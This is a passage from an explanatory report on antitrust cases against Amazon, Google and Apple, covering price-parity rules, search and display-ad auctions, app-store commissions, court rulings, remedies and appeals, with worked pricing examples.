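Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust. It doesn't want to feature an offer that shoppers could beat elsewhere, and it says it works to meet or beat other retailers' prices. An ordinary shop that refused to promote overpriced goods would do nothing wrong, and Lee and Musolff's estimates show that an algorithm that rewards low prices can make sellers compete harder. But if Amazon only wanted to protect its shoppers, it could show them the lower outside price, or feature the cheapest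 offer on the page whatever the seller charged elsewhere. The FTC alleges that Amazon sometimes hides a price even when it is the best one available on Amazon, which is hard to explain as a service to shoppers.

Judge John Chun will hear the case in Seattle without a jury. Rhodes reports that the trial is due to begin on 29 March 2027, after a last round of written replies on 23 December. The date may move. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC disagree over whether to keep it, after a judge in a separate California case called that trial's January start unrealistic. Another Seattle case concerns the customer's side of the lamp example. In October 2026 a federal judge partly allowed shoppers to sue as a group, claiming that Amazon's pricing policies made them pay more on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces, according to Law360's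 *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit*.

An FTC victory probably wouldn't break up Amazon. American enforcers have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports. A ban on particular practices is more likely, but it may not be enough. After Amazon removed a clause from its contracts in 2019, sellers still couldn't safely offer lower prices elsewhere.

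### European and Japanese measures

In December 2022 Amazon settled two European Commission investigations with binding commitments. It agreed to treat all sellers equally when choosing the Featured Offer, and to show a second offer when one differs enough from the first in price or delivery. It also agreed to let Prime sellers choose their own delivery firm, and to stop using sellers' private data in its own retail business. The second offer could help sellers reach some of the shoppers who never open the full list. But equal treatment still allows Amazon to penalize sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, as long as the rule applies to every seller.

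The Digital Markets Act does address such penalties, because it bans both price-parity clauses and measures with the same effect. The Commission named Amazon a gatekeeper under the act in September 2023. Shortly afterwards, Amazon's own brands began to lose their advantage in search, which Waldfogel found had been about 30 positions. The advantage averaged 24 positions over the whole period, so it must have fallen below 24.

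May (2025), in *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says*, reports that Amazon's products began disappearing from search results on its sites globally. This is the best evidence that the European rules changed Amazon's ranking, but the FTC filed its lawsuit in the same month, so either could be the cause. Amazon may have changed its ranking everywhere to satisfy several authorities at once, or may have withdrawn some products for ordinary business reasons.

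Germany acted under its own law. The Bundeskartellamt (2025), the German competition authority, reports that Amazon's site accounts for about 60% of the country's online retail sales. It found that Amazon calculates a changing price cap for each seller's offer, using current and past prices on Amazon and prices in other online shops. Amazon removes an offer if it classifies the price as an error. If it classifies the price as "significantly high" or "uncompetitive", the offer can't be the Featured Offer, appears lower in search and may not be eligible for advertising. Sometimes no seller meets the cap, and the page has no Featured Offer.

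The Bundeskartellamt is concerned that sellers may be unable to cover their costs if Amazon caps their prices. Wolters Kluwer puts the average net margin at 12.5% for about four-fifths of the products on the German site. At that margin, a seller earns 12.50 on a product priced at 100. If Amazon caps the price at 90, the seller loses 10 in revenue but saves 1.50 on a 15% commission, which leaves a profit of 4. Amazon also sells on the site and sets the commission, so it limits its competitors' prices and determines a large part of their costs.

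In February 2026 the Bundeskartellamt banned the price controls except in narrow cases such as price gouging. It also ordered Amazon to hand over about €59 million, its estimate of what Amazon gained from them. This was the authority's first use of that power since a 2023 reform, and the figure is a first estimate because the conduct was continuing, according to Retail Systems' *German regulator bans Amazon price controls and orders €59m repayment*. The authority suggested that Amazon could get lower prices by reducing its fees instead.

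Wolters Kluwer objects that shoppers could end up with worse offers in the most prominent place, which is a real drawback. One large German seller with 44,000 products makes almost a million price changes a day, and a shopper can't follow them without an algorithm. But the Bundeskartellamt's complaint was partly about secrecy, since sellers couldn't tell how Amazon set its price caps. Publishing the method would address that part of the complaint and still let Amazon feature low prices.

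Amazon has taken the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which will hear it on 26 January 2027 (Schebitz, 2026, *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*). Until the court rules, any change in German prices or sellers' profits will be hard to attribute to the ban. In November, *Amazon Japan lockert die Preisregel für Verkäufer* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported that Amazon had relaxed its price rule for sellers in Japan after a review by the competition authority. Amazon's rules on outside prices have therefore changed country by country under official pressure, as one would expect if sellers had too little bargaining power to change the rules themselves.

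## Google: setting the rules of search and display ad auctions

Amazon sells most of its adverts on pages it owns. Google sells adverts beside its own search results, and it also runs auctions in which news sites, blogs and other publishers sell space on their pages for display adverts, such as banners. In separate cases, two US federal judges have found that Google broke antitrust law, one in search and the other in display advertising. Both refused to break up the company.

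### How Google prices a search advert

When somebody searches for running shoes, Google holds an auction among advertisers who want to reach that person. An advertiser pays only if the searcher clicks, so a high bid for an advert that nobody clicks would earn Google nothing. Google therefore predicts how often people will click each advert, multiplies that rate by the bid and ranks the adverts by the result. The full formula also includes other factors, such as the quality of the page the advert links to.

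Suppose shop A bids $5 a click and Google expects 10% of the people who see its advert to click. A's score is 5 × 0.10 = 0.50. Shop B bids $3 and has an expected click rate of 8%, so its score is 0.24. A gets the top place but pays only enough to keep it. At $2.40 a click, A's score would be 2.40 × 0.10 = 0.24, equal to B's, so A pays $2.40.

If Google's software instead treated B's click rate as 10%, B's score would rise to 0.30 and A's price to $3.00, an increase of 25%. The same adverts would appear in the same order, with no change in bids. In 1,000 searches, A would get 100 clicks, and Google would earn $300 from them instead of $240. If the software treated B's rate as 16%, A would pay $4.80 per click.

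A can't lower the price by bidding less, because it pays $3.00 whether it bids $5 or $3.10. It can only give up the top place or advertise somewhere else. A probably won't know what happened, because it can't see B's bid or predicted click rate, and the change looks just like a higher bid from B. The hidden reserve price that the FTC alleges at Amazon would have a similar effect.

### The 2024 ruling on search prices

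In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, DC, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text adverts that appear with the results. The evidence included Google's ability to raise prices by adjusting auction settings that its staff called "pricing knobs". One of them, squashing, narrowed the gap between the winner's score and the runner-up's, much as in the second version of the example. Another sometimes swapped the top two adverts if their scores were close, so an advertiser who wanted to be sure of first place had to bid enough to score well above the runner-up. Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations in auction prices.

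Mehta concluded that Google "has profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level", as quoted in *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of court slides on the Justice Department's website. He also found that the adverts had become a worse product because Google gives advertisers less information about which searches triggered their adverts and no longer lets them opt out of keyword matching, which shows an advert on searches that resemble the words the advertiser chose.

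A price rise is profitable only if few customers leave, and advertisers mostly stayed. Google admitted that it set prices without considering what rivals charged. It argued that better adverts bring advertisers more sales, so a higher price per click can still be good value. That is a fair point about any single increase, but a firm that had to compete for advertisers would still need to know its rivals' prices.

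Advertisers stayed with Google because it handled about 90% of US searches, and about 95% of those made on phones. A shop that moved its whole budget to Microsoft's Bing would stop reaching nearly all of Google's users, since few of them also use Bing. Bing could adjust its auction in the same way, but its advertisers already buy ads from Google and could easily spend less on Bing.

Users gave Google similar freedom. An internal study in 2020 indicated that Google could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue.

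### Paying to be the default

American antitrust law allows a monopolist to charge high prices, but Mehta found that the contracts making Google the default search engine on phones and in browsers were illegal. Google paid $26.3 billion under these contracts in 2021 to Apple, phone makers, mobile networks and browser companies. The contracts covered about half of all US searches.

Anyone can change their default search engine in about a minute, and how much the default matters is hard to measure. Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser and gets about 80% of searches there, but only a tiny share of all searches. This comparison overstates the default's effect, because people who prefer Google often download Chrome and stop using Edge. When Mozilla switched the US default in its Firefox browser from Google to Yahoo in 2014, many users switched back to Google, and Mozilla left the deal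 early. A default evidently keeps fewer users when they can tell that the preset search engine is worse.

The payments also made it hard for a rival to buy default placement. Google gave Apple 36% of the advertising revenue from searches in Apple's Safari browser. Suppose Google earns $10 from a batch of searches and pays Apple $3.60. A rival that earned $4 from the same searches would have to pay Apple 90% of that to match Google's offer. Google earns more per search partly because it has more advertisers bidding and more data on what people click, and it has those partly because it is the default. Mehta found that the contracts kept rivals from getting enough searches to improve.

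Google disputes that the contracts were the reason. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's appeal: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." On this view, Apple chose Google because it was the best search engine. Even critics such as Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government, accept that Google first won the market by making a better tool than its early rivals (*The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, 2026). But Mehta's ruling was about how Google kept the market, and a firm can do that unfairly even if it first won the market fairly.

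### Remedies and appeals in the search case

In September 2025, Mehta rejected the government's request to make Google sell Chrome (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome and its AI assistant Gemini. He also ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified rivals, and to supply them with search results and text adverts while they build their own. A committee of technical experts is to help enforce these measures for six years.

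Google must also disclose material changes to its advertising auctions. In the example, shop A could then learn of the rule change behind the hidden 25% rise, but it would still pay $3.00 unless it could reach the same searchers elsewhere. Mehta didn't require Google to restore the option to match only an advertiser's exact keywords or to give advertisers more detailed data on searches.

Google may still pay to be the default, as long as the deal isn't exclusive. Mehta allowed this because ending the payments would hurt the companies that receive them, such as Mozilla, which gets most of its income this way. The court's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued in December, limits default deals to one year, so rivals get a chance to bid every year. A rival that earns $4 where Google earns $10 would still struggle to outbid it, though one with rich investors might be willing to lose money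 for a while.

Mehta thought such rivals had arrived. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote, referring to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people had begun to use for questions they once typed into a search engine. AI companies had more money and better technology to compete with Google than any traditional search company in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He said that the law required him to predict the future, and that judges should do this with humility. If AI companies were about to compete with Google anyway, a forced sale might do harm for little benefit.

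This is a version of the argument that platform power is short-lived, and it is partly convincing. A chatbot doesn't need Google's index of the web to be useful, and hundreds of millions of people tried one without a default setting steering them to it. But Google is also a leading AI company with its own shopping agents, and it can put Gemini in front of everyone who uses its search engine. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that the opposite of what Mehta predicted has happened so far. The share price of Google's parent, Alphabet, rose 45% in the year after the decision, adding $1.3 trillion to the company's value, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Much of that rise reflects hopes for Google's AI, so it is weak evidence about search alone, but it suggests shareholders didn't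 expect chatbots or the court to ruin the company.

Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing its search revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July. The states that joined the case made a similar request in October. Without a ban, they said, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Annual contracts have this weakness because the money Google bids with each year comes from the monopoly.

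The DOJ and Google jointly asked the DC Circuit to hear the search appeal as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so a decision is unlikely before 2027. They disagree about what the existing order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has told Judge Mehta's court that the government's proposed measures go beyond what he intended.

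### How a display advert reaches a web page

The display case concerns the longer chain of software that sells ad space on websites. When a reader opens an article on a news site, the publisher's ad server decides which advert fills each space. Most large publishers use Google's ad server, long known as DoubleClick for Publishers, or DFP. The ad server can offer the space to several ad exchanges. Each exchange asks advertisers' buying tools for bids, picks the best and deducts a fee. The ad server then compares the offers and loads the winning advert. The whole process takes a fraction of a second. Google's exchange is AdX, and its most popular buying tool is AdWords, now called Google Ads, which millions of small businesses use. Google estimates that the technology behind the exchange handles 55 million requests a second.

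Google works for the seller of the ad space, acts for many of the buyers and owns the main exchange where they trade. In an email, a Google manager compared this to a bank owning the New York Stock Exchange. If DFP chooses a $10 bid from AdX, Google collects a 20% fee, or $2, which it loses if DFP chooses a bid from another exchange.

For years DFP gave AdX advantages over other exchanges, starting with one that its rivals called First Look. DFP used to offer each space to exchanges one at a time, in an order based on the average price each had paid in the past, but it let AdX bid first. Suppose a rival exchange had paid an average of $2 per thousand views for a certain kind of space. AdX could take the space by offering slightly more than $2, unless the publisher had set a higher minimum. Even if the rival had an advertiser willing to pay $5 to reach that particular reader, AdX could still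 win at the lower price, because DFP did not get a bid from the rival first.

In the mid-2010s, publishers found a way around this called header bidding. They put code at the top of their pages that collected bids from several exchanges at once and passed the best one to DFP. DFP then treated that bid as the price AdX had to beat, which gave AdX a Last Look.

Suppose the best bid from rival exchanges is $4, and an advertiser using AdX would pay up to $6. If no exchange could see the others' bids, the advertiser might bid $5 to be reasonably safe, and the publisher would get $5 before fees. With Last Look, AdX can see the $4 bid and win the space with $4.01, so the publisher gets 99 cents less.

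Last Look could also give the space to an advertiser who valued it less. Suppose a rival's advertiser valued the space at $5 and bid $4, hoping to gain $1, while the AdX advertiser valued it at only $4.50. In a sealed auction, the AdX advertiser would probably have bid below $4 and lost. With Last Look, it would win at $4.01. The rival's advertiser could protect itself by bidding nearly $5 every time, but it would gain almost nothing when it won. Rivals also tended to win spaces that no AdX advertiser would pay a cent more for, and these were often the worst ones.

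Publishers could reduce the advantage by setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. If they asked AdX for at least $4.75 in the first example, they would recover most of what they had lost to Last Look. In 2019 Google gave up Last Look and introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum for Google than for anyone else. The rules took away a tool that publishers had used partly to make up for Google's other advantages and partly to keep rival exchanges in business, though a single minimum for every buyer sounds fair.

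### Why publishers kept paying 20%

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and for exchanges selling display adverts on the open web, and had illegally tied the two together. She rejected the government's claim that Google also had a monopoly in the tools advertisers use. In Montoya's summary, First Look, Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules were among the practices that let Google overcharge publishers and control how they priced their space.

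AdX's fee is some of the best evidence of lasting leverage on any platform. It stayed at about 20% for more than a decade, while rival exchanges generally charged less, and emails showed that some of Google's staff doubted the service was worth that much. AdX's fee can be compared with its rivals' much more directly than Uber's or Amazon's share can, because an exchange's fee doesn't cover insurance or delivery.

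AdX could charge higher fees than rival exchanges, even though publishers used those too, because AdWords sent most of its bids to AdX. Suppose an AdWords advertiser bids $10 for a space, and the best bid on a rival exchange is $7. The publisher keeps $8 from AdX after a 20% fee, or $6.30 from the rival after a 10% fee. AdX could raise its fee to 37% before the publisher would earn more from the rival. If the $10 bid also reached the rival exchange, the publisher would keep $9 there, and AdX would have to cut its fee to 10% to match.

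This is the same competitive bottleneck, with small advertisers who used only AdWords in the place of shoppers who use only one marketplace. Publishers reached those advertisers through AdX. The tie extended the bottleneck to ad servers, because a publisher needed DFP to get live bids from AdX. Even a rival ad server with better features couldn't offer publishers the money from AdWords advertisers, and DFP ended up with around nine-tenths of its market.

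AdWords may have sent some of its bids to AdX because AdX served advertisers better, for example with less fraud, as Google might argue. But that doesn't explain why a publisher had to use Google's ad server as well.

### The September 2026 remedies

The government asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX, publish the code that picks the winning advert in DFP and, if this proved insufficient, sell the rest of DFP too. On 2 September 2026 she refused to order the sale of AdX or the publication of the code (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). She instead adopted rules of conduct, most of which one or both sides had proposed.

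Montoya describes the main requirements. DFP must work with other exchanges the same way it does with AdX, and must share live auction data with competitors, including Prebid, the most widely used header bidding software. Publishers no longer need AdX to get bids from AdWords. AdWords may not favour Google's own exchange and ad server when it places bids, unless it must do so to meet the return an advertiser has asked for. It also may not build a private channel to DFP, though it can connect directly to Prebid. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee these requirements for six years, though the government had asked for fifteen.

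Google (2025) had already offered much of this, including making AdX's live bids available to rival ad servers, dropping the Unified Pricing Rules and accepting a ban on bringing back First Look or Last Look, though with a trustee for only three years. If the $10 example is right, the ban on favouring Google's exchange is the most important rule, because the 20% fee depended on where AdWords sent its bids. The chief executive of PubMatic, a rival exchange, said the remedies open the market to both buyers and sellers for the first time in about 15 years. If so, AdX's fee or its share of sales should fall.

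The exception for advertisers' returns could weaken the rule. Many small advertisers set a goal, such as a certain cost per sale, and let Google's software decide how to reach it. The software then has to predict which exchange will produce the better result. To know whether it favours AdX, an outsider would have to check predictions that only Google can fully see, just as shop A can't check B's predicted click rate. Google's other buying tool, DV360, which serves large advertisers, is exempt from the data-sharing and interoperability orders.

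### Brinkema's reasons and the critics

Brinkema thought that a sale would be too complex and require too much work from Google, and that interoperability and data sharing could achieve the same thing. She accepted Google's argument that courts don't use forced sales to remedy illegal tying. She also faulted the government for having no buyer lined up. Some companies had told the court they were interested but couldn't commit before examining the business, and Montoya points out that no serious buyer would. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* reports that at the closing arguments in November 2025 the judge had also raised the concern that a sale would be harder to enforce during an appeal.

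Small publishers also had reason to worry. Google told the court that a failed transfer would pose an almost existential risk to businesses such as the how-to site wikiHow, and that the government's witnesses, who came from large publishers, hadn't answered this concern. A publisher that depends on display adverts can lose a lot in a few bad weeks, while the gains from a cheaper exchange would come slowly.

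Brinkema, like Mehta, also cited AI as a reason. She thought it could "threaten the stability and growth" of open-web display advertising, though she accepted that it had affected this market less than search. Google had made a similar argument, adding that advertisers were moving to streaming, shopping sites and mobile apps.

The argument is weaker here than in the search case. Mehta expected AI companies to compete with Google for searchers, which would give users and advertisers another choice. A decline in display advertising would give advertisers other places to spend, but it would not give news sites another choice. If readers get their answers from a chatbot, a news site has fewer visitors and less ad space to sell, and it still has to sell that space through the same chain, so its bargaining position could get worse. The decline does support Brinkema's caution in one way, because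 a long and expensive separation makes less sense for a business that may soon shrink.

The main objection to the remedies is that Google still has an incentive to cheat. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that rules of conduct would require Google to act against its own economic interests and leave the court running "competition-by-decree". It warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect. According to Montoya, the government also had evidence that Google had broken remedies ordered by foreign authorities and had replaced its unpopular policies with new ones that had the same effect. The 2019 change from Last Look to the Unified Pricing Rules fits the second pattern. Brinkema gave the evidence little weight, reasoning that courts don't order a sale merely to be certain that a monopolist won't break the law again.

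Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, writes for Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had pressed for strong remedies. She expects that the order will, at best, reduce some of Google's advantages, because Google still owns both the ad server and the exchange. She supports the AMERICA Act, a bill that would bar dominant firms from owning more than one part of the ad tech chain. Lawmakers could pass such a rule without showing that it fits a particular violation, as a judge must.

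Publishers seem more interested in what the order can do for them. *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jason Kint, the head of a publishers' trade body, thinks the auction data was a bigger prize for Google than the revenue from display adverts. A company that sees the bids for millions of readers learns what each kind of reader is worth to each advertiser, and can use that elsewhere. Kint wants the judge's order enforced. Montoya thinks this will be harder because Brinkema rejected nearly all the protections against retaliation that the government had asked for. A publisher that complained to the monitor would still depend on Google for much of its income. Montoya also notes that setting up the enforcement will use up part of the six years, leaving about five for the market to change.

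The government also wanted Google to put half its revenue from AdX and DFP into a fund. The money would have paid for an independent body to run DFP as open-source software and covered publishers' costs of switching. Brinkema refused to order the code opened, which removed one of the fund's purposes.

### Europe's view and what comes next

The European Commission went further than Brinkema in a case about much the same conduct. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own exchange, both in how DFP chose adverts and in how Google's buying tools for advertisers placed bids. Brinkema hadn't found the buying tools unlawful. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that only a sale of part of the business would end Google's conflicts of interest. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, repeated in October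 that Google had to propose measures to end those conflicts.

A year after the fine, the Commission's view on a sale was still preliminary. The fine is less than 1% of Google's annual advertising sales of nearly $400 billion, so most of the pressure on Google in Europe comes from the threat of a sale. The American decision makes that threat harder to carry out, because AdX is a worldwide exchange and Google can now point to a court that thought rules of conduct were enough. The case for a sale would also weaken if the Commission sees AdWords bids start to reach rival exchanges and AdX's fee come down under the American decision.

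Brinkema gave the parties 30 days to propose a final judgment. After she unsealed her full opinion in mid-September, the Justice Department praised the order to open up Google's advertising technology but left itself room to appeal her refusal to order a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Observers told Law360 that the ruling showed how difficult such break-ups are in law and in practice. Before the ruling, Digiday estimated that a full appeal would take 18 to 30 months. Counting from September 2026, that would put a decision in 2028 or 2029.

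## Apple and Google: app stores as the route to phone users

App developers need permission from Apple or Google to reach most phone users, whereas a news site can publish its pages without asking Google. In most countries Apple's App Store is the only ordinary way to get an app onto an iPhone, and outside China most Android users get their apps from Google Play. Epic Games, the maker of the game Fortnite, has been fighting both companies in court since August 2020 over what they charge developers and how they keep rivals out.

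### What a store decides

The stores' reviewers check every app against a set of rules before anybody can download it, and they can remove it later. Once an app is approved, people find it mainly through search. Apple tells advertisers that around 65% of App Store downloads come directly after a search, and it sells the space above the first result. Rivals can bid for that space when someone types an app's name, so the app's developer may end up buying adverts to reach people who were already looking for the app.

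Apple and Google have also long required apps that sell digital goods, such as game coins, to use the store's own payment system, which deducts a commission before the developer gets the money. Physical goods and services are exempt, so Apple earns no commission on a $10 Uber fare paid on an iPhone but can earn $3 on $10 of game coins.

Android users can also install apps from outside Google Play (sideloading), but they have to click through warnings. *I downloaded the first third-party app store from Google Play* (Grush, 2026) notes that Google has recently made this harder. Apple blocks it on iPhones except in places, such as the European Union, where the law requires an alternative.

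### Why developers need both stores

Most people own one phone, and an iPhone owner can't install apps from Google Play. A developer who wants to reach everybody therefore has to be in both stores, while each user depends on one. This is a nearly pure case of the competitive bottleneck, since few people would buy an Android phone just to keep a game that had left the App Store. In *Challengers Approach*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Liu and Gedlu (2026) write that Android developers have "little practical choice" but to use Google's store.

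Apple and Google can't take the developer's whole margin, because then nobody would make new apps. Some customers can also pay elsewhere, such as a Fortnite player who owns a games console or a music subscriber who signs up on a website. But this helps the developer only if customers know about it, and for years the stores' rules stopped apps from telling them.

In August 2020 Epic added its own cheaper payment option to Fortnite, knowing that this broke its contracts. Apple and Google removed the game from their stores, and Epic sued. Fortnite didn't return to the US App Store until May 2025. Unlike a developer that sells only on phones, Epic could wait that long because many of its players were on consoles and computers.

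### From 30% to a ladder of rates

When Apple announced the App Store in 2008, its chief executive, Steve Jobs, said "we don't intend to make money off the App Store". Apple would keep 30%, which Jobs hoped would cover the cost of running the store. *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee* (Tsai, 2026), a software developer's blog post that collects commentary on the case, quotes this from court testimony by Phil Schiller, a senior Apple executive. Some time after the 2008 announcement, Schiller suggested in an internal email that Apple limit its profit from the store to $1 billion a year. He told the court that he had only meant to start a conversation.

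Larger developers still pay Apple 30% on most digital sales, though the rate on subscriptions drops to 15% after the first year. Developers who earn up to $1 million a year from the store pay 15%. Apple announced this small-business rate in November 2020, three months after Epic sued, and Google soon copied it. No rival store had forced either company to cut its fees, so legal pressure is the more likely reason.

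Epic's own store for computer games charges 12%, but it was losing money at the time of the trial, so its rate doesn't prove what running a store costs. The rates other stores actually collect are a better comparison. Amazon's app store also had an official rate of 30%, but its effective rate was 18%, and console makers often negotiated special deals with large developers. The federal judge in the Apple case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, found that 30% had given Apple profit margins above the competitive level, and an appeals court accepted this in 2023.

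### The anti-steering rule

Apple's anti-steering rule barred apps from showing buttons, links or messages that pointed users to other ways to pay. If a subscription cost $13 in the app and $10 on the developer's website, the app couldn't mention the lower price. Developers often charged the same price in both places, since few customers would find the cheaper offer.

In September 2021 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Apple's ban on steering customers to other ways to pay was worse than the card networks' similar restrictions, because many Apple users didn't know they had a choice. A shopper with an American Express card, by comparison, knows that Visa exists. She described Apple as enforcing silence by contract.

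She otherwise ruled mostly for Apple. Epic hadn't proved a breach of federal antitrust law, and Apple could go on barring rival stores and requiring its own payment system inside apps. But she found that the anti-steering rule broke California's unfair competition law. In a one-page injunction, she ordered Apple to stop prohibiting developers from including buttons, links or "other calls to action" that send customers elsewhere to pay. The injunction contained nothing about commissions.

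### The 27% fee

The injunction took effect in January 2024, after Apple's appeals failed. The court rulings in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026) describe two plans that its managers compared in 2023 to prepare for the injunction. One charged no commission on purchases made through links but tightly restricted what the links could look like. The other dropped most of the restrictions and charged 27%. Apple chose to charge 27% and keep the restrictions.

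Apple's 27% fee on purchases made through links was enough by itself to leave developers little financial reason to use them. Suppose a customer spends $10 and a card processor charges 2.9% plus 30 cents, a common American rate. Through Apple's payment system, the developer keeps $7.00. Through a link, it pays $2.70 to Apple and 59 cents to the processor and keeps $6.71, so it earns less even if every customer completes the purchase.

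Some customers give up on the way to a website. Apple called this "breakage" and calculated how many would do so. Without any commission, the developer in the example would keep $9.41 from each linked purchase, so it could lose a quarter of its buyers and still come out ahead. If it lost more, it would do better to stay with Apple. The judge found that Apple had modelled how much friction it needed to reach that point.

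Apple then required links to be plain text, use one of five approved wordings and appear on only one page, away from the page where people were buying. Users who tapped a link saw a full-page warning that Apple wasn't responsible for privacy or security on the web. Apple's staff chose the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary". By May 2024, 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use links.

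On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt. She found that Apple had chosen the 27% rate in July 2023 and only afterwards obtained a report from the consulting firm Analysis Group to justify it. She called Apple's reliance on the report a sham. She also referred Apple and one of its executives to prosecutors for a possible criminal investigation, and banned any commission on linked purchases.

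Apple collected its usual commission for more than three and a half years after the judge's original order, first while it appealed and then by replacing one barrier with another. That duration makes the case stronger evidence of durable leverage than Uber Eats's $3 charge in Jersey City.

### What Apple may charge now

The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but thought a permanent ban on any fee went too far. It ruled that Apple may charge for costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to handle links, plus some compensation for the intellectual property the links use. Apple can't charge anything until the judge approves a rate.

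On 13 August 2026 Apple proposed commissions on linked purchases of 15% for standard apps, 10% for subscription renewals and members of its partner programmes, and 5% for small developers. At 15%, the developer in the example would keep $7.91 from a linked purchase, compared with $7.00 through Apple. If the link lost it more than about 11% of its buyers, it would earn less than by selling through Apple. The proposal would therefore make links worthwhile for developers with loyal customers and a smooth checkout, and few others.

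Apple argues that a percentage fee gives it a reason to keep investing in tools that help developers earn more, and that a fee of zero would ignore what it provides. Tsai objects that Apple would be charging almost twice what it admits other firms charge for complete payment processing. Сизов (2026), in *Apple хоче стягувати 15% з покупок, що здійснені поза App Store*, reports that Apple also argues that Google charges 20% on linked purchases in standard apps and that Epic agreed to this. But Epic agreed while settling its own case against Google and arranging a business partnership with it, so an ordinary developer might not have accepted the rate.

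Apple has also taken the contempt finding to the US Supreme Court, which will hear arguments on 11 January 2027. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) explains that the Court will consider only whether a judge can punish a company for breaking the spirit of an order whose text didn't cover what it did. In its filing, Apple (2026) argues that contempt requires "clear notice of the specific conduct prohibited". This principle would favour platforms, which can usually find a new charge that the judge didn't foresee, though it is reasonable that a company shouldn't have to guess what a judge meant.

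If Apple loses, Gonzalez Rogers will probably set a fee between zero and Apple's proposal. If Apple wins, its 27% rate could return, according to coverage in *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling* (Tsai, 2026). Apple would still have to allow links. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Spotify and Microsoft have also asked the Court to uphold the finding. A decision should come by mid-2027.

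### Rival stores inside Google Play

Google lost to Epic in court much more heavily than Apple did, even though Android is the more open system. Apple makes its own phones and needs nobody's cooperation to keep rival stores off them. Google relies on other companies to make Android phones, and it used its position to discourage them from promoting or pre-installing other stores. In December 2023 a jury unanimously found that Google held an illegal monopoly. In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered it to carry rival app stores inside Google Play and to give them access to its whole catalogue of apps.

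A rival store with access to Google's catalogue can offer nearly every app in it from the first day, instead of having to win over developers and users at the same time. But when the rival doesn't distribute an app itself, the download goes through Google Play and Google keeps the revenue, so the rival can undercut Google only on apps whose developers it has signed up.

In late 2025 Epic and Google asked Donato to replace his order with a settlement. Google would cut its fees and give developers more freedom over payments, but wouldn't have to carry rival stores in Google Play. The companies had also agreed on an $800 million partnership, so Epic's interests were no longer the same as those of other developers. *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Nancy Rose, an economist at MIT, told the court the settlement was unlikely to let rivals overcome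 Google's network effects in time. The companies withdrew it in July 2026.

Google Play opened to rival stores in the US on 22 July. Three weeks later, Epic's lawyer searched it for "store for apps" in front of Judge Donato. The results included Walmart but no rival app store. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*, reports that the judge told Google to fix the search results, even for badly phrased searches, and to remove an extra tap and a warning banner that ordinary apps don't have. Google had already argued that it could put the rival stores on a separate page, according to Law360's *Epic Says Google Wants To Hide Rival App Stores In Search*.

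By early November Google had approved one rival store, Aptoide Games. Grush installed it in under a minute and found plenty of games, but thought the store felt redundant because most of them came from Google's own catalogue. Google also charges each store a yearly fee for security reviews. *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026) put the fee at $5,000 in July, and by November it was $15,000. A large games company could pay that, but a volunteer-run store probably couldn't.

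Four months is too short to judge the order. Its three-year limit may be a bigger problem, because a rival has to spend money now to attract users it might lose if Google can remove it later. Donato wants monthly reports on Google's compliance, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*.

### The Digital Markets Act

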